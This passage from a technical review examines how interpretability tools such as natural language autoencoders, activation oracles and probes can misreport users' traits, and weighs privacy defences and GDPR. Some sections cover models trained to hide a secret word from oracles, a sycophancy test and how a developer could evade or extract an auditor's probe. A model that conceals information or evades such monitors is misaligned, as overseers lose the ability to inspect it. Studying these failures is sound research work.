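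This pattern is less reassuring for privacy than for research, because wrong details often cause the harm. If a description correctly identifies a conversation as medical but names the wrong illness, it creates a false medical record.

The researchers compared the description of each text's last token with those of the tokens just before it, and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But a model's mistaken belief will recur too, as the references to Russian did. Repetition is therefore some evidence that the tool didn't invent a claim, but it doesn't prove that the claim is true of the user.

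They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstructed activation became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge whether any single claim was true.

The rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the NLAs learned to reconstruct activations better. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. These figures overstate the share of false claims, since a correct statement about what the model expects to come next also counts as unsupported.

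The same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, given only a description, picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time. A description can be both useful and false, as Šekrst and Geld warned, because training rewards whatever helps to rebuild the activation. In the stage-name example, two of the invented surnames ended the same way as the real one, so even a wrong name may have carried a useful clue.

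Rewarding true claims directly seems to help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase in which a language model checked the descriptions against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

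All these checks compare descriptions with the input text. That method doesn't work for a claim that the model suspects a user of lying, because the text doesn't record what the model suspects. The error rate for such claims is unknown.

### Oracles that guess, and oracles that learn not to see

The question put to an activation oracle can itself cause errors, because it gives the oracle material for a plausible answer. Asking whether a user has a drug problem, for example, could lead it to report one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One version of a question asked why the assistant had given its answer, and another asked whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern.

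The oracles also gave confident but fabricated answers. When asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle said that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the query. The researchers trained the oracles with a simple recipe and one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucination (false statements) and vagueness (answers too generic to be proved wrong). They trace much of the vagueness to the LatentQA training data. Many of its questions ask for details of a prompt that the activations may not readily provide, so training on them may reward guessing. To make replacement data, they had a language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question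 about the second part that activations from the first part might answer.

This and other changes, such as giving the oracle activations from several layers, raised its score for avoiding hallucination from 68.8% to 84.6%. Its answers also became more specific. The researchers still conclude that their oracles hallucinate often.

Some oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, the original oracle was right only half the time, the same as guessing. Yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases where the model was doing this from those where it wasn't fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. A "No" from such an oracle is weak evidence that something is absent, because the oracle may answer "No" even when it has picked up signs of it.

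Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out some invented answers. When the task was to name a model's secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This method works against random errors, but it doesn't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time, because those answers also agree.

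In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found a systematic error of this sort. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, and trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. An oracle trained on a model that hides the word "leaf" finds "leaf" least easily, although one might expect the opposite. The table shows how often the oracles named the right word in the condition with the largest effect.

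| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Correct word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

A probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, but the oracle often confidently gave a different word. When the researchers undid the training in some of the oracle's middle layers, the right word became more likely again. A possible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore a concept present in every training example, because that concept never helps to tell one answer from another.

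The study covered one model and five words, and the differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the secret. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an oracle trained on a particular system will read that system best. Such an oracle might miss whatever is always present and report something else instead.

### Knowledge that belongs to the verbalizer

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge and stereotypes, so its statements about a user may come from those rather than from the target model's activations. Li and colleagues showed that a language model given only the text, without any activations, can pass some popular tests of verbalizers.

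They also tested whether the recovered text alone was enough to answer the test questions. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from a full layer of activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions from the reconstruction. On most tasks this did about as well as the verbalizer. When asked for a country's currency, for example, the best version scored 82% and the verbalizer 79%. A high score on these tests therefore can't show whether a verbalizer has read the target model's knowledge or has recovered the input and answered from its own knowledge.

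Li and colleagues separated these possibilities with biographies of invented people, a design that Karvonen and colleagues later followed. In one version, each person's attributes fitted stereotypes about their name, and in the other the researchers had shuffled the attributes. The verbalizer had seen neither version. It correctly named a person's favourite board game 42% of the time with the stereotyped attributes and 1% of the time with the shuffled ones. For favourite food, accuracy fell from 19% to 3%.

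The verbalizer's answers about the shuffled people matched the original stereotypes more closely than they matched the facts that the target model had learned. If the same happened with a real user, a report of the user's nationality or religion could be a guess based on their name, presented as something found inside the model.

Comparing the verbalizer with its target may not expose such a guess, because an NLA's verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target model and shares most of its assumptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments do not separate the verbalizer's contribution from the target model's.

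*Faithful Activation Verbalization* proposes a partial remedy for question-answering tools. The verbalizer first describes the activations without access to the question, and another model then answers from that description. An analyst can then check whether the description supports the answer, although the description may itself be wrong.

There is also good evidence that verbalizers read more than the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers ran identical text through three versions of a model, each trained to hide a different secret word. The same verbalizer gave three different answers, which it couldn't have done by recovering the text alone.

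Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions can even reveal personal traits that a model struggles to identify from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the essays. The same was true of bloggers' ages. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so the descriptions may add little for an analyst who has a strong model and the text.

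An analyst can run two quick checks before believing a report. One is to put the same question to a language model that has only the text. If its answer matches the report, the activations may have added nothing. The other is to repeat the scan with activations from an unrelated conversation. If the report stays the same, it almost certainly didn't come from this user's activations.

### Patterns in networks that have learned nothing

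Simpler tools can produce false findings too. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and by chance a few seemed to respond to the photographs.

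*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on AI models has similar problems. Its simplest example uses BERT, an older language model, with every parameter set at random, so the network had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

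These two results have different explanations. The correlations were weak, and the researchers expected them to vanish after a correction for the number of tests. The probe probably succeeded because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and words such as "awful" reveal the answer.

To deal with this, the paper proposes running the same analysis on many randomised versions of the network and asking how often they do as well as the real one:

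p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Here B is the number of randomised networks. A small p means that a network without the relevant learning would rarely produce a result this good. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 randomised versions of the model. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those for the randomised versions.

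Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on random networks can produce features that score surprisingly well on automated tests of interpretability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model and found that SAEs with one part kept close to its random starting values matched fully trained ones on some measures. A clear name and convincing examples therefore do not prove that the model learned the concept a feature appears to represent.

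A probe that fails the random-network test can still disclose a user's trait if the user's wording reveals it, as in the role-played conversations. The test helps researchers avoid false claims about models, but to protect people from false claims, they must measure error rates on people whose traits they know.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also asks researchers to report their uncertainty and to say whether other explanations fit equally well. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses. Many broad scans are exploratory, but the exemption can't reasonably cover a hypothesis about a user once someone enters it in a record and acts on it.

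### Many questions produce false hits

The salmon's problem grows with the number of things a scan can report. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an analyst wants to know which SAE features are linked to fraud. The analyst tests 10,000 features, none of which has anything to do with fraud, and each has a 0.1% chance of passing the test by accident. The expected number of false hits is

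10,000 × 0.001 = 10

The analyst would have about ten features that seem to indicate fraud, and could probably find a plausible explanation for several of them. With 100 features, the expected number of false hits would be 0.1, so most searches of that size would produce none. Each test is equally strict in both cases, and the broader search produces more false hits only because it runs more tests.

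The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false hit by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false hit below 5%, each of the 10,000 features would have to be tested at a threshold of 0.0005%. Such a strict threshold will also reject some real but weak signals.

The analyst can also shuffle the labels, so that "fraud" no longer marks actual fraud, and record the best score that any feature achieves. The analyst repeats this many times and accepts a feature only if its score on the real labels beats nearly all of those best scores. This corrects for the number of features searched.

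Neither correction fits an NLA well, because nobody can say how many hypotheses the scan has tested. A list of features has a known length, but a free description could mention almost anything. An analyst who reads 50 descriptions of one conversation and picks out the most alarming sentence has made a very large number of comparisons without counting them. The analyst can solve this by treating the sentence as a hypothesis, deciding exactly what to test, and then checking it on data that played no part in suggesting it.

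### Rare traits produce mostly false flags

Even a scan that asks a single question can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 1 user in 1,000 has a certain trait. A detector catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Among 100,000 users, 100 have the trait, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. The share of flags that are correct is

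90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

The detector has an error rate of only 1%, but so many people lack the trait that it produces eleven times as many false flags as true ones. This ratio depends heavily on how common the trait is, as the next table shows for the same detector.

| Users who have the trait | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

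Test results can hide this problem, because researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of cases with and without what the detector looks for. In such a test, about 99% of this detector's flags would be correct. That figure would badly mislead a company that used the detector on all its users, which is one reason for the proposal to require validation before broad scans.

A second detector can help if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If such a detector had the same error rates and checked the 1,089 flagged users, it would keep 81 true flags and about 10 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be correct. But two tools that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes. If the model wrongly represents a user as Russian, a probe and an NLA could both report that the user is Russian.

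Breadth and rarity can also combine. Imagine a scan that looks for 50 rare traits, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors. A user who has none of them would still have about a 40% chance of receiving at least one flag:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

A reviewer could catch these errors by reading the flagged conversations, but that would disclose their contents to the reviewer, as it did with the internal coding sessions. In the one-trait example, the reviewer would open the conversations of 1,089 users, 999 of whom the detector had flagged by mistake.

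## Technical ways to limit what a scan discloses

Developers can limit disclosure by altering activations before storing them, erasing chosen traits, restricting what a tool releases, or running the tool where nobody can copy the activations. Restricting what the tool releases has worked best so far. Attempts to make activations safe to share have mostly failed.

### Adding noise to stored activations

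An obvious defence is to add random noise to each activation and store only the result:

h̃ = h + ξ, with ξ drawn from N(0, Σ)

N(0, Σ) is a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the matrix Σ sets how much noise goes in each direction. Enough noise makes it hard to tell which prompt an activation came from, but it also makes the activation less useful. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, measured this cost by how far the noise shifts the model's predictions of the next token. For small amounts of noise, the cost in nats (a unit of information) is approximately

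½ tr(FΣ)

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the predictions react to small changes in each direction, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. If each entry of the activation gets independent noise, the predictions change by half the sum of each entry's sensitivity times its noise variance. With invented numbers, noise with a variance of 1 changes the predictions by 2 nats if added to an entry with a sensitivity of 4, but by only 0.005 nats if added to an entry with a sensitivity of 0.01.

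The formula suggests adding noise where the model barely reacts to it. Bell tried this on Mistral 7B, adding noise along 128 directions in which prompts differ a lot but predictions change little. An attacker compared the noisy activation with those of 500 candidate prompts and chose the closest. The attacker was right 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other kinds of noise that disrupted the model equally.

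The improvement vanished when the attacker knew Σ. Because all the noise was in 128 of several thousand directions, the attacker could ignore those 128 and compare the rest. This identified the right prompt every time, at every noise level.

Bell tested 1,536 Gaussian settings across 32 layers of five models. A setting counted as moderately useful if the model's top prediction stayed the same at least half the time, and as moderately private if the best attacker, choosing among 50,000 candidates, found the right prompt at most half the time. No setting met both criteria, even when Bell lowered the threshold for usefulness to a fifth of the time.

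A theorem partly explains the experimental results. Suppose an activation has d entries and the operator accepts degradation of at most K from the noise. The total noise, weighted by sensitivity, is then at most 2K, so at least one direction gets no more than the average share, 2K/d. If two activations differ along that direction, the strength of the difference relative to the noise grows in proportion to d. This rules out a blanket guarantee for Gaussian noise, but the theorem doesn't show that any two real prompts differ in this way.

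One kind of noise hid the text at all 32 layers, with attackers identifying at most 0.1% of prompts at a high noise level. It gives each activation entry a variance inversely proportional to its sensitivity, so the noise in every entry disrupts the model's output equally. Bell also trained a decoder on activations from every position of 32-token passages in GPT-2 Small. The decoder recovered 94% of the passages exactly without noise, 22.6% with equal noise in every direction, and none with the sensitivity-based noise. But at that noise level, the model's top prediction stayed the same less than a fifth of the time.

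A probe might still work on activations that are too noisy for prediction, because it needs only one direction. But if the operator knows in advance which probe will be used, storing only its score is safer than storing noisy activations.

### Redesigning the model

Bell proposes avoiding this problem with a different architecture, the split-memory transformer, which divides each activation into a narrow trunk of 64 or 128 numbers and a wide memory. The model makes its predictions from the trunk alone, and the memory can influence the trunk only through a connection that starts out very weak. Training therefore concentrates the sensitivity in the trunk, while most of the differences between prompts are in the memory, where noise has little effect on the predictions.

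Bell calculated how much the best-shaped noise improves on equal noise when the attacker knows the noise's shape. The improvement was a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 for an ordinary model with 90 million parameters and about 21 to 33 for a split-memory model of the same size with a 64-number trunk. The highest factor among five existing models was 9.3. The split-memory design also achieved the combination of moderate utility and moderate privacy that none of the 1,536 settings had reached.

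However, it was a much worse language model. Its loss was 6.08 nats, compared with 4.23 for the ordinary model, so it typically assigned the correct next token about a sixth of the probability that the ordinary model did. This gap grew in tests with up to 1 billion parameters. Results also varied between training runs, with factors of about 10, 16 and 32 for three random seeds. Developers would have to train such a model from scratch.

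The evidence on noise comes mainly from single activations at the last token of short, Wikipedia-style passages, in models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. Bell did not examine releasing a model's full cache of intermediate results, and left most kinds of non-Gaussian noise to future work.

Dong and colleagues tested four simpler defences against the translation model they used for inversion. They took activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and measured how much each defence reduced performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

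| Defence | Effect on the exam score | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits | A slight change at 4 bits | Almost none |
| Setting random entries to zero | Close to guessing once 70% are zero | The recovered text still resembled the original |
| Adding noise to the input embeddings | Below 40% at a moderate level, close to guessing at a high one | Almost none at the moderate level; the high level stopped it |
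| Adding Laplace noise to the activations | A mild drop at weak settings, close to guessing at strong ones | None at weak settings |

Dong and colleagues argue that noise can't solve the problem because the remaining layers need meaningful activations. They suspect that transformers are easy to invert because all their layers have the same width, and suggest trying models with layers of different widths.

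### Keeping only the strongest entries

Deleting most of an activation is a possible alternative to blurring it. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026) tested this on image models split between a user's device and a server. The device sent only the largest 5% of the activation's entries. The researchers trained decoders to reconstruct the picture from either the positions of these entries or their values.

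The positions carried most of the information. The researchers scored the reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical images. For small photographs, the score was 0.435 with positions and values, 0.428 with positions alone, 0.145 with the values moved to random positions, and 0.142 with random positions alone.

On photographs of faces, positions alone were enough to pick the right person out of 211 on the first try 24.5% of the time, compared with about 0.5% by chance. Adding the values raised this only to 24.9%. Even for people who were not in the decoder's training data, the rate was 20.8%.

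As with Bell's noise, a weak attack gave a misleading result. It searched for a matching image without using any training data, and it recovered almost nothing from the positions in the face test. A company that tested only this attack would have wrongly concluded that the positions were safe.

The output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has two parts: which features are active and how strongly. The image study suggests that listing the active features without their strengths may protect users less than it seems to. The number of possible lists is another reason for caution. There are about 2^196 ways to choose 16 active features from a dictionary of 32,768, more than the number of possible 11-token texts with a vocabulary of 128,000.

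But that is only an upper limit on what a list could reveal, and the study doesn't show that anyone can reconstruct text from SAE features. In an image network, an entry's position partly records where something is in the picture, and shuffling blocks of positions made the reconstructions much worse. SAE features have no such spatial layout. To find out whether text can be reconstructed from them, researchers would need to train decoders on feature lists from real text.

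### Erasing a trait

A developer who is worried about a particular trait can try to remove it from the activations. The simplest method finds a direction that separates the groups, such as the weights w of a gender probe, and subtracts it. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Removing a probe's direction w from each user's activation h gives a new activation h′ for which w·h′ is zero, so the probe no longer distinguishes between users. Other directions may still reveal the trait, so some methods repeat the step with new probes. A method called LEACE provably protects against all linear probes with a single change.

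Nonlinear probes may still recover the trait. Suppose users have the trait when two entries of the activation have the same sign, and lack it when the signs differ. No linear probe can separate the two groups, but the product of the two entries is positive for users with the trait and negative for users without it.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how much information about a concept remains after erasure. They tried to erase gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, and race from its representations of social media posts. After erasure with the best earlier methods, nonlinear probes were still 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common group.

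Obliviator trains a network to reduce both linear and nonlinear dependence on a trait. Afterward, probes for the trait did no better than chance, but the method also removed some useful information, such as a person's profession. The loss was smaller for more capable models. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the loss was mild when the method could use the correct professions during training.

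*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a condition under which erasure of a trait from an activation is perfect. An encoder turns the activation into a new list of numbers, z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activation from z and the trait's label. If the decoder rebuilds it exactly and z is statistically independent of the trait, z keeps everything in the activation except information about the trait.

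The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the trait, which is rarely true of people. If most of the nurses who use a chatbot are women, erasing gender completely also erases some information about occupation. The method outperformed earlier ones in experiments, but training on a limited sample doesn't guarantee that a real system will meet the proof's conditions.

Akbari and colleagues used one list of numbers per text, but an activation log may contain activations from many positions. This is a further problem because two activations can each be independent of a trait and still reveal it together, as the two signs do in the example above.

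Erasure also requires someone to choose the trait in advance and collect labelled examples, so it offers little protection against anything else a broad scan may find. It can defeat the purpose of an audit, because an auditor who wants to know whether a model gives women worse advice may need to see how it represents gender.

### Releasing scores, redacted text or totals

A developer can leave the activations intact and restrict what the auditor receives. The most restrictive option is one score per conversation, or just a yes or no. This hides the conversation's wording, but the auditor can't see why a score is high or recognise a false alarm.

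Before anyone reads a description from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), another language model can remove names and other identifying details. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a similar step on 100 invented medical conversations. Claude Haiku 3 was told to leave out identifying information, but its summaries still revealed the user's gender in 53% of cases, illness in 49% and age in 22%. Someone who knows the user might recognise them from a combination of these details. Redaction also leaves any false claims in the description.

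A third option is to release only totals for groups of conversations. The best-documented example is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. It reads the text of conversations, not activations, but developers could handle the output of a scan in the same way:

1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out identifying details.
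2. The system groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or users.
3. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. A final model checks the descriptions for private information.

*Clio* (2024) reports that its system reconstructed the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups that contained private data.

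In 2026, three outside research groups used the system to study about 250,000 conversations each. They saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed.

Even with a minimum group size, readers can sometimes work out a withheld result from the published ones. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high. If the results show 70% low and 29% medium, the one missing conversation must be high.

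Annamalai and colleagues found a more serious weakness in a local copy of Clio. Their attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. With Claude models, the attacker identified the target's illness 39% of the time, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. This test used only 1,000 conversations, and the attack succeeded against far fewer targets in larger collections.

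Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker wouldn't know the question or the sampling period in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled and pass review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand. They may be right about the risk, but their experiment doesn't show how often the attack would work against the real system.

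Totals work well for measuring frequency, such as how often a model represents conversations as tests, but badly for finding rare faults. A hidden trigger that appears in only three conversations would fall below any sensible minimum count for reporting. Mistakes are also harder to find when nobody can read the conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, some questions that had worked on public data produced misleading categories on conversations with Claude.

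### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker knows. It requires a procedure M to include some randomness, so that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any result. For all datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and every set of results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ, which should be tiny, allows for rare failures. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11%. With ε at 5,000, one of the weak settings that Dong and colleagues tested, the formula allows that probability to rise by a factor of e^5000, so the guarantee offers no practical protection.

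Suppose a scan flags 1,000 conversations. One conversation can change the total by at most 1, so adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε protects it. At ε = 1, the published total will be off by about 1 on average. An error that small hardly matters to the auditor, but the noise limits what anyone can learn about a particular conversation.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system similar to Clio that guarantees differential privacy. It groups conversations using a differentially private method, adds noise to the group sizes and drops small groups. Each conversation can contribute up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system uses noisy counts to choose the most common keywords in each group, and a language model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

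A developer could summarise NLA descriptions in the same way, but the fixed list would exclude many of the unexpected findings that make broad scans useful. The guarantee also applies to only one conversation at a time, so for a user with 50 conversations, ε is effectively 50 times as large.

Developers can also train the model they plan to explain with differential privacy, which limits what it can reveal about any training record. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) points out that this guarantee extends to the model's explanations, because further processing can't undo it. Huang and colleagues found that their image classifiers remained accurate after private fine-tuning.

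Other studies found larger drawbacks. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which settings strong enough to reduce membership inference made the model less useful. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites another study in which explanations became much less faithful to the model. Private training also does not protect a user whose message the model is processing during a scan.

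Another approach adds randomness to the explanation itself. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method by Patel and colleagues that privately fits a simple approximation of the model around one input. Each new explanation uses up part of a limited privacy budget, so the method reuses earlier explanations where it can.

Using differential privacy to protect the scanned input means adding random noise, so the same input gets a different explanation each time. The noise also has to hide details that an analyst may want. At ε = 1, a yes-or-no answer about one person can be right at most about 73% of the time when both answers are equally likely. Differential privacy therefore suits totals across many conversations much better than investigations of single ones.

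### Keeping the activations with the developer

Secure computation can let an auditor run a tool without seeing the activations. One form, homomorphic encryption, lets one party calculate with numbers that another has encrypted. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system that uses this method to check the actions of AI agents. Software under the user's control turns a proposed action and its context into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The auditor's server compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns encrypted results, which only the user's software can decrypt.

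With 16 examples, each SealCall check took 0.176 seconds on average. All 760 encrypted decisions in the test matched the unencrypted ones. SealCall doesn't read activations, but a linear probe uses the same kind of arithmetic, so a similar system could probably compute probe scores.

The auditor would have to trust the developer to encrypt the real activations and report the scores honestly. An auditor might also want to keep the probe secret so that the developer can't train the model to evade it. But a developer who can submit any list of numbers as activations could work out the probe's weights one by one from the scores, by submitting lists with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

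Verbalizers are far too slow to run under encryption. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) estimates that running a whole language model this way takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as usual. A description that normally takes ten seconds would take between 28 hours and 12 days. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) explains that encryption handles linear steps fairly efficiently, but nonlinear ones such as attention are slow or need approximations that can become unstable.

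Secure multi-party computation divides the data between servers. For a linear probe on an activation h, one server could receive a random list of numbers r and another could receive h − r. Each server computes a partial score, and the two scores add up to the score for h. Neither server can recover h alone, but they can if they combine their data. This method also becomes very slow for large language models.

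Secure hardware is more practical for verbalizers. It runs software in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator can't read. Dong and colleagues recommend it as an option companies can use now. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggests using secure hardware for the language model and encryption or multi-party computation for small steps, such as combining scores. An auditor could run a verbalizer on secure hardware at the developer's site, so that the activations never leave the site.

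Secure computation protects the activations but doesn't limit what the results reveal. If an NLA description mentions a user's illness, the reader learns about it no matter where the NLA runs, so a developer also needs to restrict the output.

| Defence | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | The text, if the noise is strong and well spread | Much of the text at levels that keep predictions usable | Activations lose much of their value |
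| Split-memory model | Text represented in the noisy memory | Whatever the trunk reveals | Requires a new and weaker model |
| Keeping only the strongest entries | Some detail | Much of the input, at least for images | Weak signals disappear |
| Trait erasure | Traits chosen in advance | Other traits and the wording; sometimes the erased trait | Auditors can't study how the model uses the trait |
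| One score | The wording and most other traits | The property the probe detects | Auditors can't see why a score is high |
| Redacted text | Many names and other identifiers | Revealing combinations of details | Relevant details may disappear |
| Totals with minimum group sizes | Most individual conversations | Some targets of planted conversations | Rare faults disappear |
| Differentially private totals | Each record, within a proven limit | Group patterns, and more about frequent users | Noisy totals and fewer unexpected findings |
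| Differentially private training | Training records | The message being scanned | Explanations may be less faithful |
| Encrypted scoring | Activations, from the auditor | The score, to whoever receives it | Practical only for simple tools |
| Secure hardware | Activations, from people outside the protected area | Everything in the released output | Auditors must trust the hardware |

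## How data protection law applies to activations and findings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". It does not apply to anonymous data. An organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, called the controller, needs a legal basis and must follow the regulation's principles. It must also respond to people who ask to see, correct or delete their data.

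No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an interpretability tool, so lawyers have to reason from decisions about other things, such as comments by a failed bank's creditors and Lithuanian declarations of interests.

### Whether a model's weights are personal data

Data protection authorities disagree about whether a model's weights can contain personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by HmbBfDI, the authority for the German city of Hamburg, concludes that they don't. A typical tokenizer splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training leaves the model with numbers that reflect, for instance, how often "ller" follows "Mü" in a given context. The authority argues that these word fragments and the statistical relationships between them don't point to a particular person or to something a person owns, unlike the IP addresses and vehicle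 identification numbers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data.

On this view, storing a model isn't processing personal data, and people can't demand that a developer delete their data from the model itself, though they keep their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A company that deploys a model also isn't responsible if another company trained it unlawfully.

The authority knew that attackers can sometimes extract training data, but said the Court counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction requires expertise, and an attacker also needs the original training data to check that a result is real.

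The point about fragments is weak, because a paper file can refer to a person even though no single letter in it does. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles recovered some facts about invented people from a name alone, so the models must have stored something about them. The point about effort is stronger, because the oracles usually failed.

Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even in an encoded form. Authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions for every person in its training data:

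- The likelihood that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant.

The test covers all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A public model may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use. The EDPB lists attacks that developers could test, including membership inference and inversion, but warns that passing a test for one attack is evidence of resistance only to that attack.

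Interpretability tools could affect whether a model counts as anonymous. For the Board, extraction includes deducing personal data from the model itself "with little or no use of the query interfaces", which an analyst with the weights may be able to do. A model that counts as anonymous today could lose that status when better tools appear, even if nobody changes its weights.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle view. It treats the prompt as the means of identification and asks, for each application, whether someone is reasonably likely to use a prompt that would identify a person. The Board's approach is similar, and it fits the evidence better than Hamburg's general rule because models differ in how much personal data they retain. But the Board's opinions don't bind the courts.

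The disagreement matters less for a scan's findings than for the weights. If a verbalizer writes that a named person comes from Peru, that sentence is an output, and HmbBfDI accepts that the GDPR covers personal data in outputs.

### Whether activations from a prompt are personal data

The Hamburg authority also rejected a comparison between training and encryption, because no key can restore all the training texts. Activations from a prompt are much more like encrypted text, with the model's weights as the key. For this reason, Nikolaou and colleagues want activations to have the same legal protection as the prompt.

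The injectivity theorem shows that an activation can identify a text, but the GDPR's test is whether information relates to an identifiable person. Someone who recovers the question "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" still doesn't know who asked it. The argument shows that activations can be as personal as the prompt, at least for anyone who can recover it. Whether the prompt is personal data depends on what else the person recovering it knows.

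In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice considered who must be able to identify a person for data to count as personal. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, each with a code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some respondents complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

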